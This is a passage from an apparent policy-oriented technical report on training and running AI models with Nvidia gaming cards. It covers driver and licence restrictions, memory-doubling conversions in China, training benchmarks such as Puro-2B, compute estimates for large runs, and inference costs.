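Nvidia adds a restriction in software. Two cards in PCIe slots could send data straight to each other, but Nvidia's driver (the program through which the operating system controls the card) blocks this on gaming cards. Data has to go from the first card to the computer's main memory and from there to the second card. A second block prevents a gaming card from exchanging data directly with the network adapter that connects one server to another. Luo and colleagues found that both blocks are in the software only. They ran their cluster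 with modified drivers and measured the difference:

| Measurement | With the block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| One card to another, both directions at once | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay before data arrives | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| Adding up results from 8 cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| Adding up results from 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

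Without the blocks, two cards can exchange data at close to the PCIe slot's maximum speed, which is still only about an eighth of the H100's NVLink speed. The gain also shrinks when many cards communicate at once, partly because half the cards in each server have to reach the others through a second processor.

Owners of the RTX 4090 have run into the same restriction. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a user who had switched to a modified driver from Tinygrad, an AI software project, noted that recent drivers report direct transfers as disabled on the card. The restriction may hardly matter for inference on a couple of cards. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user who tested two RTX 5090s with direct transfers on and off measured a gain of only 2.7% from enabling them, in a single run.

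The Institute for Progress argues that performance per dollar matters more than the speed of a single chip, which has limited strategic relevance because a buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. But it applies this argument to chips that buyers can network in similar ways, such as the H200 and the B300, and gaming cards don't meet that condition. As a buyer adds more gaming cards, each one spends more of its time waiting for the others, unless the job needs little communication between cards.

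### Power, cooling and error correction

To match one H100 at 16 bits, a buyer needs 4.7 RTX 5090s, which together draw up to 2,700 watts instead of 700. If they run at full power all year, they use about 17,700 kilowatt-hours more than the H100, which costs roughly $1,400 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cards cost about $16,000 less than the H100 at launch prices, so the extra electricity would take more than ten years to use up the saving. This estimate leaves out cooling and the additional servers, but it suggests that where electricity is cheap and plentiful, the higher power consumption is inconvenient but doesn't prevent buyers from using gaming cards.

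Gaming cards and data-centre cards are also cooled differently. A typical RTX 4090 has a large open cooler with several fans, and the card can take up to four slots. This design keeps the noise down in a home computer, but in a server it wastes space and the cards blow hot air at each other. Data-centre cards are slimmer. The L40, for example, takes up two slots and has no fans, because the server's own fans push air through it.

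Accelerators also protect against faults. Bits in memory occasionally flip by accident, and error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the chip find and repair these errors. Such errors matter little in a game, where a wrong pixel lasts a sixtieth of a second, but in a long training run a wrong number can spread through the model. Nvidia's specifications list error correction for the L40 and not for the RTX 4090, although both use the same chip. The B300 also monitors thousands of readings to predict failures, which is valuable in a cluster where one broken chip can halt a job running on thousands of chips.

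### Nvidia's licence for data centres

Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 states that the software for GeForce cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Nvidia introduced the clause in December 2017, with an exception for blockchain processing that the current version lacks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) described the clause as a way to make data centres buy the company's more expensive cards.

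The clause covers the driver and not the card, but a card is of little use without a driver. The licence does not define a data centre. It lets users modify the parts of the driver that Nvidia publishes as source code, but forbids them to change the parts supplied only in compiled form or to bypass technical limits. Luo and colleagues withheld the details of one of their two driver changes because of the licence.

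A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then destroy all copies of the software. But the licence is a private contract, and Nvidia would normally have to pursue a dispute through arbitration in California. That seems unlikely to stop a Chinese company that wants the cards badly enough. The clause does seem to have some effect on the open market. Luo and colleagues found no widely available public rental service for the RTX 5090 and blamed the licence, though some private providers confirmed that they charged rates similar to the team's estimate.

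### Blower conversions

In November 2023, shortly after the US rule first covered the RTX 4090, Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* described a factory that a user of the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba had visited. Workers there removed the processor and memory chips from new gaming cards and soldered them onto a different circuit board. They then fitted a blower, a slim cooler with one fan that draws air in and pushes it out at the end of the card.

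A gaming card refitted with a blower cooler takes up two slots, so four or more fit side by side in a server. The conversion does not make the card faster. One factory doing this work sold the empty boards and original coolers, sometimes for less than $50. Photographs showed pallets of cards from several brands, which had reportedly reached China before the restriction took effect. The RTX 4090 was selling there for more than $2,700 at the time.

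Manli, MSI and AFOX all sold RTX 4090s with blowers, but Tom's Hardware described these cards as hard to find before the ban and almost impossible to get in China afterwards. The factories filled that gap, and their work required no secret information from Nvidia.

### From 24 to 48 gigabytes

Later conversions also doubled the memory. The standard RTX 4090 has 12 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, all on one side of the board. The modified card uses a board with room for 12 more on the back. Each pair of chips shares the data lines that previously served one chip, so the bandwidth stays at about 1,008 GB/s.

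A Russian YouTube channel, My Computer, took apart an RTX 4090 modified to carry 48GB of memory, and Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* summarised the result. The board, which the reviewer thought well designed, resembled that of the older RTX 3090, which also had memory on both sides. In a half-hour test the processor held a steady speed at 70 degrees Celsius, with the memory at 86 degrees. The fan turned at more than 5,000 revolutions per minute and reached 65 decibels, which is too loud for a desk but hardly matters in a server room. The shop that lent the card sold it for 370,000 roubles, or about $4,400.

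The parts for the conversion are cheap. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* reported that another Russian YouTuber, VIK-on, did it with a kit that cost about $142. The kit contained a blower cooler and a board with most of its components already in place. The price did not include the RTX 4090, the labour, or the 12 additional memory chips, which VIK-on took from defective cards. Soldering a large processor by hand also takes considerable skill and expensive tools. The finished card's $4,400 price is presumably due more to the shortage of RTX 4090s than to the cost of converting them.

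The conversion depends on firmware, the built-in software that starts a card and specifies how much memory it has. According to PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is slightly easier*, a leaked Nvidia version was the key to VIK-on's success. HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* reports that the replacement board came with the firmware already loaded. My Computer traced the modders' methods to a breach at Nvidia in which hackers obtained internal tools. With the firmware installed, the card works with Nvidia's ordinary gaming drivers, so its owner does not depend on the workshop for updates.

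Modders can't rely on leaks indefinitely, because Nvidia can change its protections with each generation. Still, they have doubled the memory of other cards as well. Tom's Hardware's *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM* describes a shop in the United Arab Emirates that openly offered a 22-gigabyte version of the RTX 2080 Ti, a card from 2018. 3DTested's *Modders have figured out how to slap 32GB of VRAM* reports a Chinese repair technician's claim that modders were fitting the RTX 5080 with 32 gigabytes on boards for servers, though the technician did not explain how. If the claim is true, somebody has working firmware for a card that belongs to the newest generation and needs no US licence.

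There is some evidence that businesses use such cards. Campbell, in *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, reported that Chinese cloud services were running RTX 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory and RTX 4080 Supers with 32, but had seen no pictures of the hardware and could not say how it was built. The RTX 4090 D matters more because it was legal to sell in China, so buyers could get a 48-gigabyte card without smuggling.

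None of these teardowns and reports gives a failure rate. There is reason to expect modified cards to fail more often than untouched ones, because the processor and memory are heated and soldered again, some of the memory comes from broken cards, and GDDR6X runs hotter than the memory in comparable workstation cards. A half-hour test is weak evidence of how a card will hold up over a year of continuous use. A cloud service can tolerate quite a few failures if the cards are cheap enough, but it would probably stop buying cards that broke down every few weeks.

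### The RTX 5090, and claims of 96 and 128 gigabytes

In 2025 the same business moved on to the RTX 5090. In *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090*, Khan described a video of a Chinese company that tested the cards, moved the processor and memory to a new board, added a blower and tested the result. Machines did most of the work. Khan guessed that the company had converted thousands of cards, but the video gave no count. These were full RTX 5090s, which Nvidia can't sell in China without US approval.

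Khan did not mention any increase in memory, so this conversion apparently changed only the shape and cooling of the card. Khan said the full RTX 5090 was chosen because, unlike the 5090 D, it keeps its AI capabilities. That overstates the difference, because the 5090 D lost only part of its matrix speed and none of its memory.

Reports of cards with much larger memories deserve scepticism. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* covered a card that its seller called a prototype. The RTX 5090's 512 data lines connect to 16 memory chips, or 32 if there are chips on both sides of the board. The largest GDDR7 chips available at the time held 3 gigabytes, so the maximum was 96 gigabytes. To reach 128, the maker would have needed 4-gigabyte chips, which no manufacturer had announced, or a highly unusual board with many more chips.

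Firmware would be the obstacle to making a 96-gigabyte RTX 5090. The hardware would be physically possible, because the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same processor and reaches 96 gigabytes with memory chips on both sides of its circuit board.

The same article mentioned an earlier report of an RTX 4090 with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7. That is even harder to believe, because the card has room for at most 24 memory chips, or 72 gigabytes with 3-gigabyte chips, and Nvidia built its processor for an older type of memory. The 48-gigabyte version is the only large upgrade with a detailed teardown.

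### Which gaps modification closes

The next table lists the differences again, with their causes and the effect of the modifications.

| Difference | Cause | Effect of modification |
|---|---|---|
| Size and cooling | board and cooler | closed: two slots instead of up to four |
| Memory size | board and firmware | narrowed: 48 GB on the RTX 4090, against 80 GB on the H100 |
| Direct transfers between cards | driver | closed by a modified driver |
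| Half speed with 32-bit totals | Nvidia's choice | none reported |
| Error correction | Nvidia's choice | none reported |
| Memory bandwidth | processor and type of memory | none |
| No NVLink | hardware | none |
| Energy per calculation | processor | none |
| Ban on data-centre use | licence | none, but no technical barrier either |

The added memory is slow compared with an accelerator's. If a model fills the card's memory, the card has to read all of it for each word or part of a word it generates. A standard RTX 4090 can read its 24 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds, and a modified one needs about 48 milliseconds for its 48 gigabytes. An H20 reads 96 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds. The modified card can therefore run a model twice as large, but at half the speed. This is still a gain, because the alternatives are to split the model between two cards joined by a slow link or not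 to run it at all.

Adding memory does not change a card's total processing performance (TPP), so an RTX 4090 D with 48 gigabytes stays below BIS's limit for gaming cards. The card might still be controlled under the marketing test, since a workshop that advertises it for servers arguably makes it a data-centre product. But the workshop does this inside China, after the card has been lawfully exported.

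## Training AI models on consumer cards

Researchers have trained small language and image models on consumer cards for about $50 to $7,000. Large models are much harder to train this way because a card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory holds only a small part of the model, and the cards have to exchange data at every step over links far slower than NVLink. Better software has narrowed the gap between consumer cards and data-centre accelerators since 2023, but mostly for models that fit on a few cards.

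### What has to fit in memory

A card running a model needs to store little more than the model's parameters. Training also requires a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Adam, the most common optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into updates), adds two running averages of past gradients and a more precise copy of the parameter. In the usual set-up, the parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the three numbers added by the optimiser take 4 bytes each. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this total of 16 bytes per parameter.

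A model with 2 billion parameters therefore takes up 32 gigabytes, which is all the memory of an RTX 5090. The model fits on one card only if the developer stores some of the numbers less precisely, but it fits comfortably on two. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 1,120 gigabytes, so the developer has to split it across at least 35 cards.

The card also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the card reuses to calculate the gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a single text of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) produces 68 gigabytes of activations. Developers usually store only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest. Luo, Gao and colleagues found that recalculating activations on an RTX 4090 was 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as fetching them from the computer's main memory.

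Main memory is still useful for numbers the card needs less often. In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) moved the optimiser's numbers there, and then the gradients and parameters. This let them train a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. With four RTX 4090s, they could train a 32-billion-parameter model at 51% model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses.

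The four cards were efficient, but they processed only 3,400 tokens a second. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, which for this model means 640 billion tokens. At that speed, training would take almost six years.

### Sharing the work between cards

Developers combine three methods of dividing up a training run, which differ greatly in how much data the cards exchange. Data parallelism gives every card a full copy of the model and different training texts. After each step, the cards average their gradients to keep the copies identical. Tensor parallelism splits every matrix across the cards, which then have to add up their partial results several times in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each card a few whole layers, and the card passes only the output of its last layer to the next card.

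The table shows estimated traffic for a typical 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each outputting 8,192 numbers per token. The estimates assume 16-bit numbers and, for tensor parallelism, a group of eight cards.

| Method | What the cards exchange | Data each card sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | gradients, once per step | about 280 GB per step |
| Tensor parallelism | partial results, four times per layer | about 9 MB per token |
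| Pipeline parallelism | outputs and their gradients, where one card's layers end | about 16 KB per token in each direction |

Processing more text in each step reduces the communication per token in data parallelism, because the gradients stay the same size, but not in tensor parallelism. Eight RTX 5090s working at 200 teraflops each would need about 0.26 milliseconds of arithmetic per token for this model. At the 27 GB/s that the Puro-2B team measured between eight cards with a modified driver, the exchanges for tensor parallelism would take about 0.34 milliseconds per token. The cards would spend more time communicating than calculating, even if the model fitted in their memory.

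Pipelines avoid this traffic but make cards wait. The last card has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and at the end of a step it waits again while the gradients travel back to the first card. With *S* cards in a row and a step divided into *M* portions of text, the simplest schedule leaves each card idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (*S* − 1) ÷ (*M* + *S* − 1)

Eight cards are idle 47% of the time when the work is split into 8 portions, and 10% when it is split into 64. Cards also wait when some layers take longer than others. The final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, can take as long as several ordinary layers, and the other cards wait for the one that holds it.

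RoundPipe, built by Luo, Gao and colleagues, reduces the time graphics cards spend waiting in servers that keep the model's parameters in main memory. Each card has to fetch its layers from there anyway, so any card can process the next layers. RoundPipe divides the layers into groups that take about equally long to process and assigns them to the cards in turn. On eight RTX 4090s, it was 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing systems.

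### Benchmarks since 2023

Early measurements suggested that consumer cards were unsuitable for training. In *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared three servers, with eight RTX 4090s, eight RTX 3090s and eight A800s respectively. They reported that the A800 server was more than 50 times as fast as the others at training in every set-up but one, which rounded the parameters to 4 bits. In that set-up, the consumer cards reached about half the A800s' speed.

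That factor of 50 overstates the difference between the RTX 4090 and the A800. In the team's results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the A800s were about 4 to 42 times as fast when both servers used the same method, excluding the 4-bit cases. The tests also used texts of only 350 tokens, one at a time, so the cards had very little arithmetic to do between exchanges. When the team gave each server as much text at once as it could hold, the A800s' best speed without 4-bit rounding was about eight times that of the RTX 4090s.

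Two years later, Schultheis and Alistarh trained a model of the same size on a single RTX 4090 at 4,300 tokens a second. The best result for eight of these cards in 2023, again without 4-bit rounding, was about 3,600. Part of the gain comes from doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which at most doubles the card's speed. The rest comes mainly from managing memory and data transfers better.

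Model size matters at least as much as software. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates the length of complete training runs on several kinds of card by timing a few steps and extrapolating. The table gives its estimates, in days, for training the Pythia language models on eight cards of each kind.

| Parameters | RTX 3090 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
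| 1 billion | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 177 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,250 | 77 | 32 |

The A100 has a little over four times the RTX 3090's 16-bit speed. It trained the 1-billion-parameter model three times as fast and the largest model 16 times as fast, so most of the difference for the largest model comes from memory and communication. The RTX 3090 dates from 2020 and the software has improved since, but the pattern should hold for newer cards because their memory has grown much less than their arithmetic speed.

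Consumer cards do best at fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a modest amount of new data. Using a system called RoundPipe, eight RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of A800s running older systems, for every model tested. That comparison favours the gaming cards a little, since RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 1.47 times as fast on large models. The same eight RTX 4090s could fine-tune a model with 235 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Eight such cards may be enough for a company to adapt a strong open model it has downloaded.

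A model that fits on one card can be trained without exchanging data with other cards. In *Quartet II* (2026), a single RTX 5090 trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters at 92% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.85 times as fast in 4-bit. High MFU is easier to reach on such cards because Nvidia's half-speed limit lowers the peak that MFU is measured against, and slower arithmetic gives data transfers more time to keep up.

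### Puro-2B

The most complete test so far is Puro-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens and released in August 2026. In the first phase, the team processed 439 billion tokens on 24 RTX 5090s in 10.4 days. They then obtained more cards through Yanfu Investments and processed another 960 billion tokens on 96 of them in 7.2 days. Training took 22,514 card-hours in total, or about $6,900 at the team's rate of $0.31 per card-hour.

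Price was the main reason for choosing the RTX 5090. The team also wrote that "policy and cost constraints" kept it from using Blackwell data-centre accelerators such as the GB200, which made the RTX 5090 the most practical card with 4-bit support. The team ended up training in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 also needs US approval for export to China, so the controls seem to have made the accelerator harder to get than the gaming card.

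To work around the slow links, the team used data and pipeline parallelism and avoided tensor parallelism. In the first phase, each copy of the model occupied two cards in the same server. One card held 18 layers and the other held 10 plus the slow final layer. In the second phase, each copy occupied four cards, and the last card held one ordinary layer plus the final one. Unlike home computers, the servers each had eight cards and a 400-gigabit connection to the others over InfiniBand, a type of network made for data centres.

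On 24 cards, each RTX 5090 sustained 238 teraflops, which the team counts as an effective MFU of about 73%. Its convention takes account of the two precisions. Since 72% of the operations used 8-bit numbers and 28% used 16-bit numbers, the highest speed the card could reach is:

1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 419 + 0.28 ÷ 209.5) ≈ 327 teraflops

The result would be 57% rather than 73% if measured against the card's full 8-bit speed. The 73% also applies only to the first phase, which covered less than a third of the tokens. On 96 cards, the speed fell to 192 teraflops per card, or 59% when calculated the same way as the 73%.

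By a rough calculation, much of the fall comes from averaging gradients between servers, which takes the same time however many tokens each card has processed. Each step covered 6.3 million tokens and took about 13 seconds on 24 cards and 4 seconds on 96. The gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model take up 4 gigabytes at 16 bits, and averaging them takes about 0.4 seconds at the speed the team measured across three servers. That is 3% of the longer step and 10% of the shorter one. The 10% is probably an underestimate, because exchanges between twelve servers are likely to be slower than between three.

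In the team's tests, Puro-2B averaged 57.8% over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, a slightly smaller model from 2024, scored 60.7%, and the earlier Qwen2-1.5B scored 55.1%. The team did not check all of Puro-2B's training data for overlap with the test questions, so its score could be somewhat too high.

Luo and colleagues estimate that training Qwen2.5-1.5B would cost about $217,000, more than 30 times the $6,900 for Puro-2B. Cheap cards explain only part of the difference, because by the team's figures the Qwen model also took about ten times as many operations. Each operation would therefore cost roughly three times as much for Qwen. The $6,900 excludes failed runs, preliminary experiments, data preparation and salaries. Still, a university group trained a respectable small model in under three weeks on graphics cards sold for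 gaming.

### Two cheaper experiments

Block coordinate descent saves memory by training only part of a model at a time. In *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided models into three blocks and updated one while the other two stayed fixed. Only the active block needs gradients and optimiser state, so memory use fell by more than 45%.

In the paper's cost table, training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $3.37 with ordinary training on eight RTX 4090s and $3.29 with the new method on four, a saving of 2.4%, while the time nearly doubles. For a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s, the new method cost 20% more than ordinary training. The abstract says that the method lowers the cost of training the 7-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s "to approximately 2.6%" of that of ordinary training, which is almost certainly a slip for "by approximately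 2.6%". Its claim of a reduction "to approximately 33%" for the A100 and A800 has the same error, since the savings in the table average 33%.

The table also favours the RTX 4090 over accelerators on cost, because the team trained in 32-bit arithmetic. Ordinary training cost $3.37 with the RTX 4090 and $26.30 with two A800s. At 32 bits, an RTX 4090 is more than four times as fast as an A100, the chip on which the A800 is based, but that advantage disappears at the 16 or 8 bits developers normally use. The method's main benefit is that it needs about half as many cards.

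Image models can be much smaller than language models. *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-image model trained on one rented RTX 4090 in about 160 hours, for less than $55. The model has 206 million parameters, compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1, a leading image model, and was trained on 625,000 images. For most of the training, its middle layers processed only a quarter of each image, which reduced the computation needed. The result is impressive for the price, but it is little evidence of how well consumer cards would train larger models, because using a single card avoids the delays that arise when several cards have to wait for one another.

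### How many cards a leading model would take

Puro-2B provides a starting point for estimating what larger runs would need. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 2 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations

Over 22,514 card-hours, this averages about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per card. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 56,000 RTX 5090s. They would cost $112 million at launch prices and draw up to 32 megawatts, not counting servers or cooling. About 12,000 H100s could do the same work if they ran at the same share of their peak speed.

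The next table applies this rate to some known training runs. The figure for Google's PaLM comes from Zhang and colleagues. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from applying the formula above to the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1.

| Run | Operations | RTX 5090s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B (2026) | 1.7 × 10²² | 9 |
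| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 |
| Hypothetical run | 10²⁶ | 56,000 |

Leading American laboratories now rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their models. The computation used for training rose fifteenfold from PaLM to Llama 3.1, in a little over two years. If that pace continued, the largest training runs of late 2026 would take more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would require about 300,000 cards at Puro-2B's efficiency.

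The real numbers would be higher because efficiency would fall. A developer using 10²⁶ operations and following the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter would train a model with about 900 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model would fill the memory of 450 RTX 5090s. Even if the copies split the optimiser state between them, the parameters and gradients of each copy would fill more than 110 cards, not counting activations.

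If the developer uses a pipeline of 120 cards, with about one layer on each, the 56,000 cards can hold about 470 copies of the model. Even if each step covers ten times as much text as in Puro-2B's training, each copy gets only about 33 texts per step. By the formula for the simplest pipeline, the cards would then be idle 78% of the time. Better schedules or shorter portions of text would recover some of the idle time. The usual remedy is to shorten the pipeline with tensor parallelism, but this needs fast links that gaming cards lack. Luo and colleagues say that a larger model or cluster would require a new design for memory and communication.

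DeepSeek-V3 is a more realistic target. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it needs little arithmetic for its size. But all 671 billion parameters have to be held in memory, and the chips exchange tokens in nearly every layer. DeepSeek trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia had made for China. Each chip averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, only a third of the H800's 16-bit speed, although the chips did much of the work at 8 bits. RTX 5090s would probably lose considerably more time to communication. If they reached a third of Puro-2B's efficiency, the run would take about 5,500 cards. A well-funded company could plausibly attempt this, although it would be a large engineering project with an uncertain result.

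### Training over the internet

Some methods let distant computers train a model together while exchanging data only rarely. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for several hundred steps before the sites average their changes. For a model like Puro-2B, a set of changes is 4 gigabytes and takes more than five minutes to upload at 100 megabits per second. Uploading after every 4-second step would be impractical, but uploading after every 500 steps takes about five minutes for every 34 minutes of calculation.

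DiLoCo reduces the traffic between copies of a model, which could allow a developer to spread a run over several buildings, or to combine clusters too small to train a large model in reasonable time. It helps much less with the particular weakness of consumer cards, which is the traffic within each copy of a large model. Every site would still need over a hundred RTX 5090s to hold one copy of a 900-billion-parameter model, and those cards would have to exchange data constantly. A gamer with one card could take part only if the model were small, or if the sites ran a pipeline over the internet, which would add delays.

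Low-communication training has so far made it easier to use scattered data-centre chips, but not scattered gaming cards. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents on servers with eight H100s each. The consumer-card runs described above all used a single machine or servers joined by a fast local network.

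## Running AI models on consumer cards

Consumer cards can run small AI models at a lower cost per answer than data-centre accelerators. A few cards used together can compete with an H100 on a model that just fits in the H100's memory. They fall behind when running the largest models or serving many users at once, because both need more memory and faster links than these cards have.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

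A language model handles a request in two phases. First it reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, fetching each parameter from memory once and using it thousands of times, so the speed of this phase depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Then the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read nearly all the parameters again for every new token, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write.

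Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026) tested an RTX PRO 6000 in *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*. The card reached about half its peak 8-bit speed while processing a 32,000-token prompt. While generating text, it used 76% of its memory bandwidth for one user and 93% for 37 users at once.

The writing phase has a simple upper limit for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

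A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the chip reads all of it for each token.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | does not fit |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | does not fit |
| RTX 4090 with doubled memory | 48 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 29 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,597 GB/s | 46 |
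| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 96 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 114 |

At 29 tokens a second, the modified RTX 4090 generates text faster than most people read, so it is fast enough for one person. The H100 generates text about three times as fast and processes prompts about six times as fast, so the RTX 4090 falls further behind on long prompts. Processing 1,000 prompt tokens with this model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or at least 0.85 seconds on an RTX 4090 and 0.14 seconds on an H100.

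Two RTX 5090s together can hold the model. If each card takes half the layers, only one works at a time, and the limit is 51 tokens a second, the same as for a single card with enough memory. If the cards split every matrix, they read at the same time and the limit doubles to 102. But they must also exchange results about 160 times per token, so the actual speed is below that limit.

### Many users and their stored conversations

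A chip that serves one user leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Batching uses more of that capacity because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to generate the next token for many users. This is why a commercial service costs much less per token than a private machine with one user.

Each conversation needs memory of its own, though. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far, because computing them again would take too long. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures of Jiang, Glušac and colleagues imply about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 7,600 tokens takes up 2.5 gigabytes. The chip also has to read this stored context for each new token, which changes the limit:

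total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ (parameters + users × stored context)

After loading the 35-gigabyte model, a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 has room for five such conversations and an H100 has room for 18. With that many conversations, the RTX 4090 can produce at most about 105 tokens a second in total, and the H100 about 750. The H100 is now seven times as fast, up from three, mostly because it has more memory left after loading the model.

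### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large memories

Most large open models now have a mixture-of-experts design like DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts, or sub-networks, in most layers and uses eight per token, and Kimi-K2 uses eight of 384, according to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026). At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 GB but needs only about 37 GB for any one token. Memory with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s could therefore allow up to 27 tokens a second, compared with 1.5 if the model used all its parameters for each token.

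Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less at first, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the choices were random, six users would need 5.5 times as many experts as one user, so batching them would save little reading. With 64 users, the chip would have to read 87% of the experts, and more users would add little to that. A provider therefore wants hundreds of users on each copy of the model, which takes a lot of memory.

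The biggest open models are getting harder to fit on gaming cards. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits, their parameters alone would fill the memory of 25 and 44 RTX 5090s, respectively.

### Small models

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on an RTX 5090. The card generated up to 6,894 tokens a second with prompts of about 256 tokens and heavy traffic, but 411 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and eight requests at a time.

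The second result used quantisation, which rounds a finished model's parameters to less precise numbers, in this case 4-bit ones. This also leaves the chip less data to read. At 16 bits the card generated 260 tokens a second. Storing the parameters at 4 bits raised this to 314, and also calculating at 4 bits, which the RTX 5090's hardware supports, raised it to 411. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3% to 75.1%. A 12-billion-parameter model lost about four points on the same test, which might matter for some uses.

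Knoop and Holtmann put the cost of electricity at $0.0015 per million output tokens for short prompts, $0.029 for 8,000-token prompts and $0.138 for 32,000-token prompts. Including the $2,000 card, spread over two years of constant use, but not the rest of the computer, raises these figures to roughly $0.006, $0.11 and $0.47. Most of the increase with prompt length comes from processing the prompts. Counting input tokens as well as output brings the cost below one cent per million in all three cases. Published costs can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more only because one test counts input tokens and another doesn't.

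Knoop and Holtmann split the model between two RTX 5090s, which gave little benefit over a single card. The pair was 29% faster with 8,000-token prompts, but 11% slower with shorter prompts and 64 users. For a model this small, it is better to run a separate copy on each card.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs* that the RTX 4090 performed very well per rental dollar with an 8-billion-parameter model. It offered about 1.9 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the A100 and H100. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the A100 and H100 did well on long prompts with short answers, while older workstation-class cards with 48 gigabytes of memory were better value for short prompts with long answers.

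Which card is better value also depends on whether a company buys or rents. An H100 has 1.9 times the RTX 5090's bandwidth and 4.7 times its 16-bit speed but costs about 12 times as much to buy, so the gaming card is better value to buy for both reading and writing if the model fits. Rental prices differ less. *BOute* (2026) lists $0.89 an hour for an RTX 5090 and about $2.64 to $3.07 for an H100. At three times the price, the H100 is better value when 16-bit arithmetic limits speed but worse when bandwidth does. Calculating at 4 bits removes most of the H100's lead in arithmetic.

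### Models that need several cards

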